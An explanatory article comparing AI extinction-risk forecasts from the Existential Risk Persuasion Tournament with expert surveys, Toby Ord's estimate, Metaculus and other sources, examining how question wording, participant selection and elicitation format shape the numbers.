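# AI risk estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared with other surveys and forecasts

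## How the tournament produced its AI risk numbers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people how likely nuclear war, artificial intelligence and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The answers about AI drew the most attention. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of very accurate short-run predictions, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%. Several other surveys and authors have given higher figures. The differences could come from the question, the people who answered it, the way the organisers obtained the estimates, or real disagreement about AI.

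The project began in summer 2021, when economist Ezra Karger and psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run it. Karger, now FRI's research director, discussed the tournament on the 80,000 Hours podcast in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He recalled that after COVID-19, he and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of opinion on long-run catastrophes. They found individual authors' estimates, some think-tank reports and a poll that people at a conference had filled in quickly.

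### Participants and stages

According to a summary the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote with Bridget Williams, the tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change, and about 30 of them were AI experts.

The name "superforecaster" comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015, in which five teams competed to predict geopolitical events. A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won, and its top performers became the first superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives as a typical question whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The events were more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose questions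 for which a reasonable answer fell between 10% and 90%. The XPT asked superforecasters about events up to 78 years away, and many of them gave those events odds well under 1%. It is disputed whether their skill extends to such questions.

Everyone in the XPT had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on matters such as AI progress. The work then went through four stages:

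1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged these into mixed teams, whose members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

All of this happened in writing on an online platform. Participants explained their forecasts as they went, and each team compiled a wiki with the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. According to Karger, participants wrote more than five million words in total. To encourage good arguments, FRI had teammates vote on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and paid the winners cash prizes.

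### Paying for forecasts of 2100

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because a bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone to put in more effort in 2022. When a question will have an answer soon, organisers can use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. FRI set money aside to pay bonuses under a proper scoring rule in 2024 and 2030.

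For the later dates, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organisers recruit people with strong track records, split them into two groups that cannot see each other's work, and ask each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and honest, her best guide to its median is her own careful estimate of the truth.

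Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another could all settle on an easy answer. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, because no one gains by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues make three assumptions under which only the high-effort answer can win: at least one forecaster always does the hard work, the others know this, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

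That third assumption fits AI risk badly, because superforecasters and AI experts both spent months on the question and still gave very different estimates. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that a forecaster who thinks her peers are biased will shift her answer towards their bias, and that one with private information has a reason to ignore it. It proposes large teams as a remedy for the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

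The evidence for the method comes from a randomised experiment in which about 1,500 members of the public forecast questions that would soon have answers. One group earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third.

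The XPT used reciprocal scoring differently, asking participants for three answers to each long-run question: their own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. Only the two predictions counted towards the reciprocal score. The published medians are of participants' own beliefs, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI did not pay for accuracy on those. FRI's post on the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is true of the exercise as a whole but not of the numbers that people quote. The 0.38% and the 3% therefore resemble the answers of the experiment's unpaid group in lacking a payment for accuracy, although prizes for good explanations and months of argument gave XPT participants other reasons to answer carefully.

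Participants with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted others' forecasts better, tended to give lower risk estimates. In the top fifth of scorers, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. This pattern is not a reliable reason to favour the lower estimates, partly because five experts are so few. Hadshar and FRI also note that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, and that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts together for years, so a high score may reflect acquaintance as much as judgement.

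### The questions and the medians

FRI spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament asked about two outcomes:

- **AI catastrophe:** AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.
- **AI extinction:** AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000.

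Both definitions are based on numbers of people, so a future in which AI takes permanent control of the world but leaves most people alive meets neither. The extinction threshold is also very hard to meet, as participants noted. One team observed that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes may have about ten thousand members, twice the threshold. On that reasoning, an AI would have to seek out remote populations that posed no threat to it.

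The table gives the final medians that Hadshar and FRI published. Each figure is the chance that the event happens by the column's end date, so later figures include the risk from earlier periods.

| Outcome | Group | n | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
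| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction estimates can leave a different impression from the difference in percentage points. For extinction by 2030, the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters', but only two hundredths of a percentage point higher. For extinction by 2100, it is about 8 times the superforecasters' and 2.6 percentage points higher. The ratio therefore shrinks between the two dates, while the difference grows more than a hundredfold.

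Whether to compare forecasts by their ratio or by the difference in percentage points depends on the decision. The ratio matters when someone multiplies the probability by the size of the loss. In a population of eight billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths and a 3% chance to 240 million, so a safety measure could fail a cost-benefit test on the first figure and pass easily on the second. Percentage points matter when the aim is to keep a risk below some ceiling. Karger's example was a 5% ceiling for AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' 2.13% is already below it, while anyone who accepts the experts' 12% would need to cut the risk by more than half. The very large ratios in the 2030 column are somewhat suspect because they depend on people being able to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-five-thousand chance, a skill that researchers have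 hardly tested.

The superforecasters and experts seem to disagree much more about whether an AI catastrophe will happen than about whether one would lead to extinction. Their median probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of nearly six. The extinction median is about 18% of the catastrophe median for superforecasters and 25% for experts, which is fairly close. These percentages are only a rough guide, because medians from separate questions do not combine as neatly as one person's probabilities would.

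The superforecasters and experts nearly agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 0.0043% and the experts' was about 0.004%. Both groups could start from a long record of how often such events occur, so the experts could handle a very small probability when they had data to work from. This agreement counts against the idea that the groups differed on other questions because the experts were worse with small numbers or simply more pessimistic. Before the tournament, Karger had thought the experts might give higher estimates on everything.

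The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about nuclear war. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from it by 2100 was about 0.5%, against 0.07% for superforecasters, a ratio close to the one for AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) lists AI as the widest gap in percentage points. It also reports that participants with high estimates for AI tended to have high estimates for biological and nuclear dangers. The agreement on asteroids rules out a bias that raises every number, but people may still differ in how fragile they think the world is when humans create the danger and history offers no base rate.

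### How far debate moved the forecasts

FRI had hoped that debate would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. In the private first stage, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was about 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell only from 12 to 8.

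All of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their forecasts, since the superforecasters also lowered theirs and so moved away from the experts. Karger noted that the change is statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but warned against putting much weight on it because news during those months might have moved the experts as much as their opponents did. Dropout also complicates the comparison, and a commenter under FRI's announcement cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Karger thought the people who left would probably not have changed their minds much, so he trusted the final medians more than the measured shift.

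*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. According to the article, this is puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

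The tournament's format may be part of the reason participants didn't persuade each other more. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and some childish. In one recurring exchange, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In comments on FRI's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory, and another had wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind a disagreement. Better discussions might have changed people's views more, but the XPT's results don't show whether they would have.

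Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, and FRI has not updated the figures since. They therefore predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November.

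## What each source asked, and what it found

The estimates in the table answer different questions, though people often compare the XPT's medians with figures of 5%, 10% or more as if the question were the same. The table includes Toby Ord's estimate from *The Precipice* (2020), results from AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and figures from the public forecasting site Metaculus and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. "Existential catastrophe" is Ord's term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. "HLMI", or high-level machine intelligence, is ESPAI's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

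| Source and date | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord alone | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | About 2120 | None | 10% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 559 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | None | HLMI exists | 5% |
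| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | None | HLMI exists | 5% |
| Metaculus, about 2023 | Site users | AI failure cuts the population by over 10% | 2100 | None | 3.99% |
| Metaculus, about 2023 | Site users | AI failure cuts the population by over 95% | 2100 | None | 1.9% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith alone | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5% |
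| Survey of AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause specified | 2100 | None | 25% |

Some of these gaps may be due to sampling error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives 95% confidence intervals for the XPT medians, calculated by repeatedly resampling the participants. The interval for AI experts is 0.49% to 10%, which includes ESPAI's 5% and just reaches Ord's figure. The 29 responses are therefore too few to show that the XPT's AI experts were less worried than AI researchers in general. The superforecasters' interval, 0.10% to 0.75%, excludes every other number in the table.

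### Ord's one in ten

Ord's estimate covers more outcomes than the XPT's because it includes cases where AI takes permanent control but people survive. The period it covers also ends about twenty years later.

In *The Precipice*, Ord explained why he put the risk from AI as high as one in ten, even though the danger is speculative. For unprecedented events, he preferred to start from an overall impression of the risk and adjust it, rather than start from a tiny probability and raise it only when hard evidence arrives. He noted that the starting point matters a great deal when evidence is scarce. He began with what he took to be the general view among AI experts, a roughly one in two chance that AI agents would outperform people at almost every task within a century. If that happened, he argued, it should not be shocking if those agents took control of the future from humans, especially as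 aligning them with human values looked hard. His total of one in ten implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe once such agents exist.

Ord asked readers not to take the number as precise. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, quotes his caveat that the figures are there "to show the right order of magnitude". That would make one in ten roughly 3% to 30%. The low end of that range is close to the estimate from the XPT's AI experts but far above the superforecasters' estimate. Aird also lists a reply to the book by James Fodor, who put the risk at 0.05%. Fodor counted only one route to catastrophe and gave the figure mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. (Hadshar and FRI list his estimate as 0.0005%, which appears to be 0.05% converted to a fraction, 0.0005, with the percent sign left on.) *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*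 also raises the concern that readers could anchor on Ord's figures.

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord restated his estimate of one in ten for AI and said that none of his numbers had "moved that far". He thought language models had mixed effects. They are not inherently agents and have been trained on a vast amount of text about human values, so he thought the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. But the largest technology companies had begun to race one another. He counted it as an improvement that governments had started to take the danger seriously. He saw no clear direction for the overall risk.

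In later interviews, Ord seems more confident that powerful AI is coming. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) he called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now". In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred. That interval implies a chance of nearly 90% that it arrives within a century, whereas his 2020 estimate assumed one in two. If the danger once such AI exists were still one in five, the total risk would rise to almost 18%. This is not Ord's own calculation, and he may now think that danger is smaller.

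Ord and the superforecasters give reasonably close ratios of nuclear risk to natural risk, at 10 and 17 respectively. They differ much more on the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, which is 100 for Ord and 5 for the superforecasters. Their figures therefore only partly support Hadshar and FRI's remark that the two disagree on the size of the risks but agree that AI is roughly ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, and nuclear war ten times as dangerous as natural risks.

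| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2.3 |

As the multiples in the last column show, Ord nearly agrees with the superforecasters about nuclear war and asteroids but gives much higher estimates for AI and engineered pathogens, two technologies with a short record. General pessimism alone would not produce this pattern. Ord's broader definition may explain part of the AI gap, because an AI could more easily ruin humanity's prospects while leaving people alive than a nuclear war could. The definition explains the pathogen gap less convincingly, and that gap is larger still. However, the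 pathogen figures had less scrutiny, because FRI collected them in a single survey after the tournament to avoid spreading dangerous information.

### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The commonly quoted 5% comes from a question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% probability among five kinds of overall impact on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question had no deadline, and extinction was only an example of an extremely bad result.

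The survey also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of the question. Two of the versions had also appeared in the 2022 survey. The preprint of the 2023 results (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of each version and the answers to it.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
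|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| HLMI, with an "extremely bad" result | None | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

In both years, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment from losing control of advanced AI was twice the median for the same outcomes from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is one way AI advances could cause those outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than the whole category. Respondents saw a randomly assigned version of the question, so a difference in opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Any twofold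 gap between surveys could have an equally trivial cause.

When the question added a hundred-year deadline, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. Assuming HLMI made little difference to the median either, which makes sense if most respondents expected HLMI anyway. The combined 2023 forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. Ord's estimate does depend on the condition, because he gave such AI only even odds. The question that assumes HLMI should therefore be compared with his implied estimate of one in five, which makes him about four times as pessimistic as the median researcher rather than twice.

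Answers also varied widely around the medians. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave the bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and these high answers pull the means well above 5%. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Zhang and colleagues got a lower median, 2%, for the same kind of outcome when they surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019.

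No one knows how much of the 5% is about extinction itself. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and AI researchers often seem more worried about problems short of extinction. The *FAQ* listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they were still unpublished in late March 2026.

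Different audiences can also give very different answers to similarly worded questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the "future AI advances" question from people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers had added a few words to the question and offered bands instead of a blank box, but these changes are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in the median.

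### How Metaculus arrives at its figures

The Metaculus figures in the comparison by Hadshar and FRI, 3.99% and 1.9%, come from several linked questions. The chain has three steps:

1. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks about a fall of that size within any period of five years, from any cause.
2. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to an AI failure.
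3. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if it occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more.

Multiplying the first two answers gives the chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying that result by the third gives the chance of near-extinction. The site's community prediction was 35% for the first question around August 2025, and 30% and 45% for the other two in late 2024. These imply a 10.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 4.7% chance of near-extinction.

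These are well above the figures Hadshar and FRI quote, partly because Metaculus can combine forecasts in more than one way. The community prediction summarises users' forecasts, while another version gives more weight to users with good track records. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post whose author also wrote the question series, uses the weighted version. It put AI catastrophe at 3.06% and near-extinction at 1.56% in June 2022. By September 2023 these had roughly doubled, to 6.16% and 3.39%. The figures of 3.99% and 1.9% fall between those dates, so they are probably weighted too.

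The June 2022 Metaculus forecasts make the fairest comparison with the XPT, which began that month. For catastrophe, both used almost the same event and the same deadline, and Metaculus's 3.06% is only 1.4 times the superforecasters' 2.13%. For the worse outcome, Metaculus's figure is four times the superforecasters', but the two definitions differ greatly. Metaculus's 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive, which is 80,000 times the XPT's threshold of 5,000. The superforecasters and the Metaculus users may have disagreed much less about AI than their extinction figures suggest.

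Different people answer each question in the chain, however, so the product need not match what any one of them believes. The forecasts also change a lot. In about October 2024, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* page showed a community prediction of 68% for the question about a 95% fall (226 forecasters). By about December, it was 45% (241 forecasters). Multiplying the 68% by the other October values, 30% and 37%, gives a 7.5% chance of near-extinction instead of 4.7%.

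Incentives may also distort forecasts of extinction. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy on extinction questions is to answer as low as possible, because nobody will be around to lose points if the forecast is wrong. A commenter under the post feared that some forecasters take this seriously. Another replied that hardly anyone forecasting now will be alive in 2100 to care about points, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the motive to cheat.

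### How much the wording explains

FRI's follow-up survey of XPT participants can be used to estimate how much the condition and deadline matter. FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, and then give the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. The first row of the table gives the follow-up respondents' tournament forecasts.

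| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

ESPAI's median is 5%, which is 22 times the superforecasters' unconditional estimate of 0.225%. Assuming AGI by 2070 raises the superforecasters' estimate to about 1%, and extending the forecast by a century raises it to about 3%. ESPAI's median is then only 1.7 times theirs. With the same two changes, the AI experts' estimate rises from 2% to 7%, which is above ESPAI's median.

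The original gap still reflects a real disagreement, because a person who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2070 should give a lower unconditional estimate than someone who expects it soon. Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' estimate but raised the experts' by only a sixth, so the superforecasters seem to have expected any extinction to come much longer after AGI than the experts did. The experts' estimates depended more on the kind of AI described. When FRI replaced AGI with "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, the experts' estimates dropped to 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200, while the superforecasters' stayed at 1% and 3%.

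The comparison with ESPAI is only approximate. The 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts who answered the follow-up had lower tournament medians than the full groups. The follow-up also did not define extinction and, read literally, did not require AI to be the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, the same as their answer when they assumed AGI. Some of the apparent effect of AGI may therefore come from people counting other causes of extinction.

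ESPAI's "extremely bad" category can include permanent disempowerment, while the follow-up asked only about extinction. This further mismatch could shrink the remaining gap or even reverse it. If half of the researchers' 5% were for outcomes that people survive, the 2.5% left for extinction would be slightly below the superforecasters' 3%. Ord's estimate is harder to reconcile with theirs. His implied one in five is still nearly seven times the superforecasters' figure after both adjustments, and survivable catastrophes would have to make up about 85% of his total to close the gap.

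## Who answered, and how the numbers were drawn out

Two surveys with the same question can produce different results because different people chose to take part or the organisers collected and averaged the answers differently. The XPT and ESPAI both relied on volunteers.

### Who joined the tournament

Critics of the XPT often say that people already worried about AI were overrepresented among its experts. About 42% of the experts reported attending a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that counts AI risk among its main causes, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. These figures cover all 80 experts, and the shares among the 30 or so who worked on AI could be higher or lower.

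FRI's recruitment made this kind of skew likely. It wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose the experts based on their publications and work history. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the group was in many ways a "convenience sample", and that its members were perhaps younger than people usually expect experts to be. He would have preferred to sample from a defined list of about 2,000 people.

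It is harder to tell how much this raised the experts' 3%. Some people start going to meetups because studying AI has worried them, while others become worried at the meetups. Only in the second case would the experts' social circle have influenced their estimate.

Karger replied to the critics that selection could run either way. The most worried experts may have refused to spend 50 hours on forecasts when they could have spent the time reducing the danger. But three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the risks were negligible. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the true gap between superforecasters and experts is wider than the published one. Adding three very low answers to the 88 would move the median by less than two places in the ranking, so those three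 refusals alone would hardly matter. Karger was less concerned about selection among the experts because their estimates resembled those in earlier expert surveys, but the same kind of selection may have affected those surveys too.

Skilled forecasters outside the XPT gave much higher figures. In September, while the tournament was still running, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, barring an earlier catastrophe. Its eleven forecasters ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and the lowest estimate matched that of the XPT's median AI expert. Ties to effective altruism may explain part of the gap. Five of the eleven had not been heavily involved in the movement before they joined the group, and their combined estimate was 14%. That is still more than six times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe, although the two questions differ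 because a takeover need not kill anyone.

The evidence for Samotsvety's forecasting skill is weaker than the group's reputation suggests. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* noted that one member's record on Metaculus was about as good as the site's combined forecast, and expected the whole group to beat the site comfortably. This was a prediction about the group, based on one member's record on questions that had already been settled. Still, if Samotsvety's members are as good as they seem, skill at short-run forecasting does not by itself lead people to an AI risk estimate below 1%.

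### Who answered the survey of researchers

About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took ESPAI in 2022, and 15% did in 2023, when it contacted roughly 20,000 and 2,778 responded. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, in which case including the non-respondents would lower the 5% median. The response rate is low enough to allow this, because respondents who gave 5% or more made up only about 7.5% of everyone invited. The median for everyone invited would stay at 5% only if about half of the non-respondents would also have given 5% or more.

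AI Impacts has several reasons to think that people's views on AI risk had little effect on whether they answered its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who opened the survey could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction.

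The most persuasive evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. People who had thought so little about the danger are unlikely to have taken the survey to publicise it.

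Uninterested respondents can't stand in for researchers who stay away because they dislike such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Two of the twelve who replied said that one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as helping people who want to slow AI down. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common this motive is. But suppose a tenth of non-respondents stayed away for this reason and would all have answered zero, while the rest would have answered as the respondents did. The median for everyone invited would still be 5%. It would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which is also 5% because so many people gave that round number.

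Other differences in who replied partly offset one another. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher median risks, so representing them fully might have raised the survey's risk estimates slightly. The 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that implies an expected rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited.

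### How far selection can move a result

A much more strongly selected group gave much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, and the lowest answer was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median. People rarely make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, so almost anyone in this group would be expected to give a high figure. The organisers acknowledged this and said that publishing only the answers of those who consented added further bias. The question also covered extinction from every cause and combined it with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

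*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of the paper's two authors, also co-wrote the book and gave the talk. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably made their estimates higher. The median estimate was in the 40–60% band before the event and the 60–80% band afterward. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

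Another question in the same survey shows more clearly how the audience differed from other groups, because it used the same wording as earlier polls. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI advanced a good deal between these surveys, but the gap of more than 50 percentage points between two groups at the same university is probably due in large part to who came to the event.

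### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed 912 members of the public about existential risk, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Williams and FRI describe the respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

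FRI then went back to respondents from the same sample with a different form. It gave them ten probabilities for comparison, including:

- 1 in 2 that a coin lands tails
- 1 in 300,000 that lightning kills a given person over a lifetime
- 1 in 10,000,000 that a random newborn becomes US president

It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Asked in percentages | Asked in odds, with examples | Fall |
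|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which caused the drop. People mostly see odds used for very rare events, such as lottery wins, and percentages used for events that could easily happen, so the format might matter by itself. Respondents might also have taken the examples as a hint about what sort of answer FRI expected. In a later round FRI removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they may have had little grasp of small probabilities, or may have been using the bottom of whatever scale they had to say that the risk was very low.

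The lower answers are not necessarily better. Comparison figures can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. There is no known true figure for AI extinction to check estimates against, but people clearly attach very different numbers to the same attitude. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction and then put it at about 15%.

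When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI had not tried the second form on superforecasters or experts. Their answers would probably change less than the public's did, because many of the experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters work with probabilities regularly. Both groups had also entered very small percentages for asteroids and other natural causes, so the experts presumably meant their 3% for AI to be much larger.

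Even if the experts' estimates fell by less than the public's, the drop could still be large. A thousandfold drop, which would be far smaller than the public's, would turn the experts' 3% into 0.003%. If the superforecasters' estimates fell by the same factor, the ratio between the groups would stay the same, but the absolute risk would become negligible. If the experts' estimates fell by a larger factor than the superforecasters', the two groups would disagree less.

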